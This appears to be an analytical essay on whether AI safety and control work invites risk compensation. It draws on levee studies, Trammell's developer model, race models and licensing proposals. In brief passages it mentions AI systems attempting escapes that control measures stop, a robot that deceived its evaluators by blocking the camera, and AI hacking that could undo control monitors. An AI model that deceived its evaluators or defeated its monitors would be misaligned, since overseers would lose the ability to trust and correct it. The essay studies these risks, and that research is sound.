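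Optimists reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can improve enough. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also requires precision, which becomes increasingly hard to improve, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. If AI helps with safety too, protection and danger may stay evenly matched for a while, but danger will eventually get ahead by chance.

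Another reply is to reduce the harm that a failure does. The philosophers think that this faces the same obstacles and may also delay failure until systems are more dangerous. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, because although the climber would climb higher, she could also grab them as she fell. Control resembles the handles more than the chalk, since it is meant to limit the damage that a hostile system can do. It might not do so once systems are much more dangerous, which is close to what worries Kulveit.

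The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. One is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on. Another is that a more severe first failure would teach people more. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. However, they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that a severe failure would end all climbing for good and a mild one would not. Kulveit expects moderate accidents to be enough to make people stop. If only a severe accident would do that, little useful warning is lost when safeguards prevent moderate ones.

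The philosophers also discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. They argue that someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, if the later attacks are certain and saving the village does not affect them. They question both conditions in the case of AI. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and an AI industry that seems safe might attract more money and reach catastrophe sooner. These objections rely on the same factual claims as Kulveit's and Dai's arguments, so decision theory cannot settle the matter without evidence about how people respond.

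### Building behind flood levees

Some of that evidence comes from levees, embankments that keep rivers off the land beside them. Researchers call the extra building that levees encourage the levee effect. In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared American areas before and after levee construction with areas that had no levees. They found that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50%, an effect that lasted for decades but weakened over time.

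In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues studied records of thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use data. They found that urban growth sped up more on protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties, though in some counties growth slowed after a levee went up. The effect also seems to have reversed over time, which they attribute to better regulation. They measured urban area, not flood losses.

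The evidence on population is less clear. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) followed American neighbourhoods for eight decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936 and compared places on either side of protected-area boundaries. House prices rose behind the levees, but population density rose or fell depending on how Ouazad and Kahn set up the analysis. In their simulations, three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain when the government could not commit to a long-term plan, because it built a much larger levee system.

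People may also drop other precautions. *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019) found that levees in American cities were associated with a higher value of homes at risk. Once a levee was officially accredited, residents were no longer required to buy flood insurance, which left them more vulnerable.

None of this shows that levees increase total losses. If each flood does the same damage per house as before, a levee that stops nine floods in ten raises expected losses only if the exposed property grows more than tenfold. If the property grows by 50%, expected losses fall by 85%. A levee failure can be much more destructive than an ordinary flood, but with 50% more property it would have to do nearly seven times as much damage per house to cancel the benefit.

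According to UC Davis, modelling of the Sny levee system on the Mississippi found that it prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind the levees, and 22% of the commercial buildings, face a higher risk than they would without them, because a levee failure is so destructive.

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Bangladesh, where the Jamuna River has a levee on only one bank. In *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) compared two rural areas and two towns with different levels of protection. Population density had grown faster in the better-protected places. In the 2017 floods, the death rate per 100,000 people was 3 in the protected rural area against 1 in the unprotected one, and 2 in the better-protected town against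 1 in the other. These rates amount to about nine deaths across the four places, so a few more or fewer could have changed the result. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution. The protected areas also suffered less damage from ordinary floods.

Extra building can also lead to costs much later. A channel completed in 1924 reduced the flood risk in the Japanese city of Niigata, and in the 1930s and 1940s the city reclaimed land from the river. This narrowed the river and left it able to carry less floodwater, so the government had to build a second channel, which opened in 1972. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, put the cost of the second channel at 365 billion yen, or about $2.4 billion. They studied only one river and had to reconstruct what would have happened without each project.

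Across Europe, flood losses have grown more slowly than the economy. In *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) modelled 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020. Direct losses rose from €37 billion in the 1950s to €71 billion in the last decade studied, but fell by about two thirds relative to GDP. Deaths fell nearly fivefold. They estimate that better flood protection reduced harm by 14% to 21%, depending on the kind of harm, not counting floods that it prevented entirely. However, they did not model the levee effect, so protection may have caused some of the growth in exposed property.

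The levee studies give good evidence of partial compensation but only weak evidence of more-than-full compensation. They also support part of Kulveit's point about lost lessons. Paprotny and colleagues cite research showing that people and institutions prepare better after major floods, and Ferdous and colleagues cite research finding less such adaptation where levees give very strong protection. But European countries could recover from their worst floods and learn from them. If an AI catastrophe were irreversible, years of prevented accidents could not make up for a single failure in the same way.

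### A false sense of security

People who live behind a levee may think the danger of flooding has gone, even though the levee could fail. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways in which AI safety work could lead people to think the same about the dangers of AI.

The work might make a system look safer than it is. For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Control researchers are less likely to make this mistake because they assume the system may be hostile, but they could still overestimate their own safeguards.

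A method might also work on current systems but fail on later ones, so people could mistake a temporary lull for lasting safety. This comes closest to Kulveit's dam. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited because Microsoft did not use existing methods to make Sydney better behaved, since the episode raised awareness without doing much harm. Finally, companies might do safety work mainly for show, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

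Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, that researchers say whether a method is likely to work on stronger ones, and that developers keep the ability to withdraw a system after release. They expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if institutions deal with these problems. They also warn that even a developer with an accurate view of the risk might deploy too early, because other people would bear much of the harm.

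### Disclosing stopped attempts

Kulveit's argument is strongest if the public learns nothing useful from an attempt that a safeguard stops. If companies had to report such attempts, and outside auditors confirmed what the system had tried to do and what it could have achieved, people would get much of the warning without the accident. Companies would also find it harder to pass off a narrow escape as routine, and leaders and regulators would see how often the safeguards were being tested. Disclosure would do less to answer Cappelen and colleagues, because a published report does not stop AI from becoming more powerful unless somebody acts on it.

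A report may never move people as much as deaths do, but control can still break even. In the earlier example, the failed attempt was sure to become public and had a 50% chance of producing a strong response. Control would break even there if a stopped attempt had a 40% chance of producing the same response.

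## A model of one developer choosing how much risk to take

Dai's and Kulveit's arguments depend on guesses about how people would react to better safeguards. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell instead worked out what a single rational developer would do. He found that such a developer might respond to safety work by taking so much extra risk that catastrophe becomes more likely, even if it has no rivals and judges the danger correctly.

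### The developer's choice

In Trammell's model, people outside the company first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer sees the result and then chooses *C*, which is how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys it, or both. If the developer chose first and outsiders added safety work afterwards, the work could only help, because the developer could not respond to it. Trammell thinks reality lies somewhere between these two cases. He also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so outside work cannot crowd it out.

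After deployment, the AI either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*).

Survival is certain if *C* is zero and becomes less likely as *C* rises. Each unit of capability adds a hazard of 1/*S*, so doubling safety work halves the hazard per unit. Trammell explained in reply to a reader that *C* = 0 represents the most capable AI that poses no existential risk, so a developer that chooses *C* = 0 can still sell harmless products.

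Trammell sets the developer's payoff from a catastrophe at zero. If everyone survives, the payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the dangerous AI than catastrophe. He measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit adds one unit of payoff. The developer chooses *C* to maximise its expected payoff:

*P*(*C* + *k*) = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

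A little more capability raises the payoff from surviving but lowers the chance of surviving. The derivative of the expected payoff with respect to *C* combines the two effects:

exp(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*].

This is positive while *C* + *k* is less than *S*, so the developer keeps adding capability until *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no greater than *k*, even the first unit of capability isn't worth the risk, so the developer chooses zero. Substituting *C* = *S* − *k* into the survival formula gives *P* = exp(−1 + *k*/*S*).

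### What the developer thinks of life without AI

The effect of safety work now depends on *k*. The table gives the probability of survival for three values of it.

| Safety work (*S*) | *k* = −1 | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |

If *k* is zero, the developer considers life without the AI as bad as being wiped out. It then raises capability in exact proportion to safety work, so compensation is full and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do.

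Trammell considers a positive *k* more typical. The developer then has something to lose, so it deploys nothing dangerous while safety is poor. Once *S* exceeds *k*, it starts to deploy, and the chance of survival falls from 100% towards 37% as safety work continues, because the developer more than offsets the safety gains. With *k* = 1, for example, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 halves the hazard per unit of capability, so capability could double without adding risk. But the developer wants to double *C* + *k* from 2 to 4, which means tripling capability from 1 to 3.

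A developer with a negative *k* considers life without the AI worse than catastrophe. It takes enormous risks even when safety is poor and has less reason to take more as safety improves, so compensation is only partial.

Early aviation makes the result for a positive *k* less strange. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

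### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also explains the result by comparing the developer to a shopper buying carrots and potatoes on a fixed budget. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, the shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but she may buy more or fewer potatoes. If she finds the two nearly interchangeable, she will switch to carrots. If she likes a fixed ratio of them in her stew, she will spend some of the savings on potatoes.

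Capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Doubling *S* is like halving the price of carrots, because it lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival. It doesn't make certain survival any easier to achieve, since the developer could already have that by choosing *C* = 0.

With *k* = 0, capability and survival are each worthless without the other, and the developer uses the whole reduction in risk to gain capability. With a positive *k*, survival is worth something by itself, so the developer can partly substitute one for the other. When safety work makes adding capability less risky, the developer then gives up some survival for more capability. A government that funds this kind of safety work is in effect subsidising capability.

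### A limit on useful capability

In the model so far, the developer can always gain by adding capability. In practice, every developer has a performance limit, the most it could achieve or use at a given time if it ignored safety. Beyond some point, a larger system costs more to run than it earns. Suppose that *k* = 1 and the limit is *C* = 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Probability of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
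|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 12 | 3 | 78% | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 3.62 |

As safety (*S*) improves, survival falls until *S* = 4 and then rises. Up to that point, safety concerns limit how much risk the developer takes, and it responds to each improvement by adding more risk than the improvement removes. From *S* = 4 onward, the developer cannot add any more risk, so further safety work lowers the total.

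The effect on survival therefore depends on how much safety improves as well as where it starts. From *S* = 2, doubling the safety work lowers survival from 61% to 47%. Tripling it brings survival back to 61%, and larger increases raise survival above that.

The developer's expected payoff rises throughout, even while survival is falling. It would welcome the safety work and might well pay for it.

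Trammell uses heroin and alcohol to illustrate the two sides of the U. Far fewer people use heroin than alcohol, presumably because heroin is so dangerous, so many more would use it if it were harmless. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than either drug does today. Flying is on the other side of the U from heroin. Passengers would gain little from a reckless pilot beyond a slightly cheaper ticket, so safer aircraft have meant fewer crashes per flight. A stock-car driver is further from the limit than an airline pilot, because going slightly faster may win the race.

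The sharp turn at *S* = 4 comes from the simple way the model limits capability. Trammell expects that a real developer would approach its limit gradually and that safety work would always lead to at least a little more risk-taking.

The depth of the U also depends on the survival formula. Trammell tried another, *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*, in which the first increases in capability add almost no risk. With *k* = 0 and no limit, compensation is still full, and survival stays at two thirds. With *k* = 1 and a limit of 3, survival still falls and then recovers, but its lowest point is about 73% instead of 47%. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for AI, so the model gives stronger evidence that compensation can be more than full than it does about how much harm would follow.

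### Mistaken beliefs

A developer may think its systems are safer than they are. If it always believed there was twice as much safety work as there was, it would choose *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With the same *k* and limit as in the table, survival would be 37% at *S* = 1 and 22% at *S* = 2. The developer takes more risk at both points than it would with accurate beliefs, but more safety work lowers survival whether or not its beliefs are accurate.

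Compensation becomes stronger when the developer overrates the improvement itself. If the developer judged *S* correctly at 1 but believed it was 4 when it was really 2, raising *S* from 1 to 2 would take it from deploying nothing dangerous to deploying up to its limit, and survival would drop from 100% to 22%. A company would make this mistake if it correctly distrusted a system but trusted a new way of monitoring it too much.

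One reader concluded that it is worth telling people when a project has reduced risk by much less than they believe. Other things being equal, Trammell recommends work that is more effective than it seems. He admits this is hard to arrange, because a developer usually has to know about a method to use it.

### The delay before a developer responds

Safety work lowers risk until developers react to it, which takes time. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, survival is 78% while capability stays at 1, and falls to 47% only once the developer raises capability to 3. Anyone who measured the effect before then would conclude that the work had succeeded. Trammell warns that safety researchers should not take much comfort from seeing nothing speed up in the month after a paper.

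He would choose work in areas where this delay is long. The delay probably varies a lot depending on what a company is waiting to do. A company with a finished model could release it within days of getting a good enough safeguard, but one that still had to train a larger model would need months.

### Helping the less capable system

Some safety work helps one kind of system much more than another. A developer with *k* = 1 might have a medium system with *C* = 1 and an advanced one with *C* = 3. The chance of survival is 61% with the medium system and 22% with the advanced one. The developer's expected payoffs are 0.61 × 2 ≈ 1.21 and 0.22 × 4 ≈ 0.89, so it deploys the medium system.

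Research that raised survival with the advanced system to 50% would increase that system's payoff to 2. The developer would switch to it, and survival would fall from 61% to 50%. Research that made the medium system 90% safe would instead raise survival to 90%. It would also make the developer less willing to switch to the advanced system, which would have to be at least 45% safe, up from 30%, to match the medium system's new payoff of 1.8.

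Trammell therefore prefers work that does more for the safety of systems a company would deploy anyway than for the safety of systems it was afraid to deploy. Control research may be partly of this kind, since Redwood Research does not expect control alone to make wildly superintelligent systems safe. But control is also meant to make a system usable when a company has shelved it because it might be scheming. Trammell also notes reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that developers may already be working on the safety of the ones they are about to release.

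### Doubts about the model

A commenter on Trammell's post worried that casual readers would assume that strong compensation obviously applied to AI. Strong compensation requires what the commenter called "meaningful restraint", and the commenter saw none at the time and thought there might never be any. Trammell largely agreed that restraint was absent in 2024, but he guessed that it had a good chance of appearing once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The pauses of 2026 may be an example of this.

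The same commenter argued that technical safety research also teaches people how dangerous AI is. If developers disagree about the risk, the least worried one is likely to press ahead, so research that brings their views together could help even where extra risk-taking would otherwise outweigh the direct safety benefit. Trammell replied that, if so, concern about risk compensation was a reason to make sure safety research kept teaching people about the danger.

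Another objection was that nothing about the payoff formula is specific to AI companies. The commenter doubted that company leaders and outside safety researchers value combinations of safety and capability very differently, since many safety researchers also hope for great things from AI. The commenter thought the two groups mainly disagree about the facts. Trammell thought their values did differ, because someone who cares mostly about the next few decades has more reason to hurry than someone who cares about all future generations. He accepted that disagreement about the facts might matter more.

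This objection affects whether compensation counts as harm. If the developer has the right values and understands the risk, the AI's benefits justify the lower chance of survival, and the rising payoffs in the table are good for everyone. Compensation is a problem if the developer is mistaken about the danger or cares less than other people about avoiding a catastrophe.

After the first of these comments, Trammell added to his introduction that it was not obvious to him whether risk compensation was a big deal for AI. He did not think anything in the post was specific enough to settle a particular case. He also suspects that compensation is usually only partial, because most attempts to make things safer seem to have some of the intended effect when researchers measure them.

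### The dangerous valley

In the example with a limit of 3, the developer values life without the AI at 1. Suppose another person values it at 10 but gains just as much from capability. With *S* = 1 nobody deploys anything dangerous, and this person's payoff is 10. At *S* = 4 the payoff is 0.47 × 13, or about 6.1, and it does not return to 10 until *S* is about 11.4. In between, the safety work makes the developer better off and the other person worse off.

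Guest and colleagues call the range of intermediate safety levels the dangerous valley. In this range, a selfish developer gains by deploying the system even though society as a whole loses, because other people would bear much of the harm (an externality). The developer wouldn't deploy a very unsafe system, since even a selfish developer would lose by it, and a very safe system does little harm.

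In a simple case, a successful deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole. In a catastrophe, the developer loses 40 and society loses 980. On average, the developer gains if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Developer's decision | Expected effect on society |
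|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | Hold back | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | Deploy | −80 |
| 1% | +9.5 | Deploy | +10 |

Safety work that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% leaves society 80 units worse off, but further work that cuts it to 1% leaves society better off than at the start. A safety project that stops partway can therefore be worse than none. Guest and colleagues add that a company can enter the valley without knowing it, because estimates of the risk are so uncertain. They also note that a capable enough model may be dangerous during training, so the same problem arises when a company decides whether to begin or continue a training run.

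### Licensing and other remedies

Guest and colleagues mainly suggest licensing, which would require a developer to get permission before training or deploying a risky system. In the example, a regulator that applied society's 2% threshold would refuse a licence at 10%. Reducing the risk from 30% to 10% would then do no harm, and the developer would have a reason to pay for the work needed to reach 2%. This works only if the regulator's incentives are closer to the public's than the developer's are, which Guest and colleagues consider likely but not certain. A regulator that accepted a 15% risk would license the system at 10% and leave society in the valley.

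They also propose a windfall clause, which would make developers share profits above some very high level. If it took half the developer's gain in the example, the developer would deploy only when the chance of catastrophe was below about 11%, instead of 20%. That would narrow the valley but would not stop the deployment at 10%. Finally, governments could restrict access to very large computing clusters, and companies could better protect their models from theft, so that fewer people could deploy a dangerous system. Guest and colleagues warn that restricting computing power might concentrate power in too few hands.

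No general licensing system exists yet in the United States. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several proposals go further:

- The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported in November that it was gaining support but that moderate Democrats might not back it.
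- Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. They also want a duty of care for AI companies, which could make developers answer for more of the harm they cause.
- Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

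The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft could matter a great deal, because a model with a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe some years later is deep in the valley but might not meet the test of being "imminent".

Trammell suggests combining safety work with a limit on capability. In his model, a legal limit of *C* = 1 would keep survival at 78% when *S* = 4, instead of letting it fall to 47%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), shows that the form of the limit affects how much compensation remains. Gan models one company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. He compares several rules, including two that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed.

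A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in each month, for example to 1%. When the ceiling binds, the company slows down just enough to stay under it, so better safety research lets it go faster at the same monthly risk. The rule therefore builds in risk compensation, but the company can't speed up so much that the risk in any month exceeds the ceiling. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, a ceiling that delays development by 12 months would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

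By contrast, a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to capability research stops the company from responding to better safety by speeding up, so all of the benefit goes into lower risk. In the same scenario, one such rule lengthens a crucial period of development from 18 months to 30, however well the safety research turns out. But if the safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer.

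Safety audits give less protection against compensation when speed isn't limited. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

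### A fixed willingness to pay for safety

Shlegeris's usual model of developers, which he explains in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), makes better safety techniques look much more attractive. In this model, a developer has to trade safety against usefulness and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. That loss can be measured as a slowdown. For example, a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all of the company's work by 20% would. People who want more safety can either improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice gives more protection, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more, which Shlegeris calls increasing its safety budget.

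He has two kinds of developer in mind. One is a reasonable company that shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind it. The other cares much less about the risk but makes concessions as long as the burden stays below a certain level, perhaps because valuable employees threaten to quit. If those employees can choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that reduce risk most for the burden they impose.

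Better techniques help in both cases, but for different reasons. The reasonable company might well respond by taking more risk, as Trammell's developer does, but it weighs the risk as the safety advocate would, so the advocate should be glad of the result. With the less concerned company, techniques help because its budget stays the same when they improve. Trammell's developer has no fixed budget. At *S* = 2 it gives up two of the three units of capability it could have, and at *S* = 4 it gives up none. If it had kept giving up two units, doubling the safety work would have raised survival from 61% to 78%, as it does before the developer responds.

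The two models therefore differ on whether a company's willingness to sacrifice usefulness shrinks as its safeguards improve. A budget won by employees could stay fixed if they insisted on the same concessions every year, or it could shrink, because employees who feel safer may be less willing to quit. Shlegeris mentions an opposite effect for the reasonable company. If extra capability is worth less and less to it, it will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, though he thinks this effect is weaker than it seems because advances spread between companies.

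### When Shlegeris thinks his model fails

Shlegeris thinks the model works poorly when pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the safety advocate's. A company that wants to calm badly informed employees will choose the measures that calm them most easily. One that must satisfy outside risk assessors will work on whatever the assessors can justify to their own audience. Legislators may require particular safeguards years in advance, after companies have lobbied to change the wording. In these cases, the company does not have a general budget that it spends on the best available protection. Shlegeris thinks such cases may well be more important than the simple ones.

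He is also sceptical of rules that cap the yearly risk of AI takeover at some percentage. He expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which most regulators would consider insane. A government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than argue over which to allow. If such a rule did exist and companies were meeting it, he would almost certainly conclude that the assessments were wrong, not that the limit was too high. Licensing would then fail to keep society out of the dangerous valley, because a regulator could approve a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe, believing the chance was 1%.

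Shlegeris sees this as a point in favour of control, because outsiders can test whether a safeguard would stop a hostile system more reliably than they can test whether a system is aligned. That makes control harder for a half-hearted company to fake. A commenter was less confident, and worried that as AI systems get better at hacking, they could undo much of what control techniques achieve, since many of the monitors are open to attack. Shlegeris has become less keen on relying on a few employees to put in place techniques that demand little of the company, and more interested in getting companies to accept larger sacrifices for safety.

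## Models of competing developers

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, so it uses a safety improvement only to get more from its own AI. A developer with rivals has another reason to use it this way, because it will fall behind if they use the improvement to go faster and it does not. Since 2022, economists and political scientists have built several models of such races, some between companies and some between states. In most of them, competition increases risk-taking. How much of a safety improvement this risk-taking cancels varies widely between the models, mainly because their assumptions about how a developer wins differ.

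### A breakthrough that everyone shares

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version, introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle in which safety researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance. They explain the method to every relevant company and government, but some years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

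In the model, developers that accept more danger can reach higher performance, which makes them more likely to win. A safety breakthrough lets every developer build its old system with less risk, or a better-performing system with the same risk. A developer that uses the whole gain for safety may lose to a rival that uses it for performance, so they all move towards performance. Modeling Cooperation thinks risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of safety measures like seat belts and bicycle helmets, but that competition can cancel the whole benefit.

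This can happen only while developers have performance left to gain. Once they reach their performance limit, further safety improvements lower the risk, as in Trammell's model. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that limit, so Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. Safety research could also raise the limit if it helped to produce more capable technology, and Modeling Cooperation expects that even careless companies would then compensate somewhat.

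In this model, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Control research probably doesn't meet the first condition, since its advocates don't expect it to be enough for wildly superintelligent systems. However, Trammell's model produces a net increase in risk without any competition, so control research could still raise total risk in other ways.

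### A simple race

A small invented example shows how competition can cancel a safety improvement exactly. Suppose that *n* developers each choose how much effort to put into a race. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort, *X*. Everyone survives with probability exp(−*X*/*S*), where *S* is again the amount of safety work. The winner gets 1 if everyone survives, and all other outcomes are worth 0. A developer that puts in effort *x* therefore expects

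(*x*/*X*) × exp(−*X*/*S*).

Extra effort raises the developer's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/*x* − 1/*X* and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding effort until the two rates are equal. If all *n* developers are alike, *x* is *X*/*n*, and the condition becomes (*n* − 1)/*X* = 1/*S*. Total effort is then *S*(*n* − 1), and the chance of survival is exp(−(*n* − 1)).

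The probability of survival does not depend on *S*. Doubling the safety work doubles the developers' effort, and survival stays at 37% with two developers and 14% with three. The danger in this model comes from rivalry, since a lone developer would win with any effort, however small, and so would take almost no risk.

A performance limit changes the result, as in the safety-performance tradeoff model. The table shows two developers, first without a limit and then with each developer's effort capped at 1.

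| Safety work (*S*) | Total effort, no limit | Survival, no limit | Total effort, limit of 1 each | Survival, limit of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 8 | 37% | 2 | 78% |

Compensation can be full even when the developers have something to lose. Suppose that a surviving loser gets 1 and the winner gets 2. With two developers and no limit, total effort falls to *S*/3 and survival rises to 72%, whatever *S* is. Trammell's developer overcompensated when it had something to lose, because it wanted capability for its own sake. These developers only want to be ahead of each other, so they gain nothing from doubling their capability if the rival does too. Real companies want both capability and a lead, since a better model also brings in new customers.

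### Laggards who deploy early

The example treats all developers as equals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race between two states to deploy a technology, in which one state may be behind. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up at random over time. In each period it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the top level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs an amount between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Where the model allows several outcomes, they report the one with the least risk.

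In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster at each attempt, and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states hold back while the gap lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Below about 17%, both deploy the most capable version they have. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy immediately instead of waiting, and overall risk would rise. Once both are deploying their most capable versions, any further safety improvement lowers the risk.

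States with higher enmity reach that point sooner, because they are willing to use dangerous technology to avoid losing. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, although enmity itself never makes the race safer. Similarly, in the safety-performance tradeoff model, safety research helps more when companies are careless.

Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard far behind has little to gain from a gamble, so it waits. One close enough to have a real chance of winning may gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing. If it caught up, it could compete with the weaker, better-understood version of the AI, and the risk would fall. They found the same pattern with more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

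For AI companies, this suggests that a control method could matter most to the company in second or third place. A leader that can already win with a system it understands may not change its plans, but a laggard might use the method to justify deploying a system it had been afraid to use. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have made powerful versions much safer. In other cases, they suggest making a weaker version safer so that states will choose it over a more powerful one.

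### What rivals know about each other

Companies often don't know how far ahead or behind they are, especially when their rivals keep their best models for internal use. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, races are less risky when states know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

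Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can tacitly agree to go slowly because each expects the other to start racing if it speeds up. If a firm can hide its internal progress for some time, it can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out and reacts. A longer delay makes this more tempting, although the firms can still hold back, however long the delay, if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

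### Two ways of making AI safer

Fudenberg and Koh's model also separates two kinds of safety progress that the earlier models combine. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises on its own at a fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

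In the simplest version, the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant, λ. Firms that start at the threshold can stay there permanently only if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is more than (1 − *g*)α, racing at full speed forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader would do better by slowing down for a while. Between the two values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

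For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At λ = 1.2, the firms can keep to the threshold and run no risk. If safety research cuts λ to 0.4, they can no longer sustain permanent restraint. Racing is still an equilibrium, and if they race forever, a disaster is eventually certain. But if research also speeds up the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6 and restraint becomes possible again.

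Control research could raise the threshold by letting companies safely use somewhat more capable systems. It could also lower λ by making a disaster less likely when companies exceed it, which would weaken their reason to hold back. The same safeguard might do both. In the model, though, the threshold rises at a fixed speed that firms can't influence, whereas real companies do much of the safety work themselves.

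Gan finds weaker compensation in a race between three companies than in his model of a single company under a risk ceiling. Each racing company divides up its computing power as the single company does. The three compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. All three lose everything if any of them causes a catastrophe. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month period in which AI takes over AI research, a figure he borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

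If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to 34% for larger improvements.

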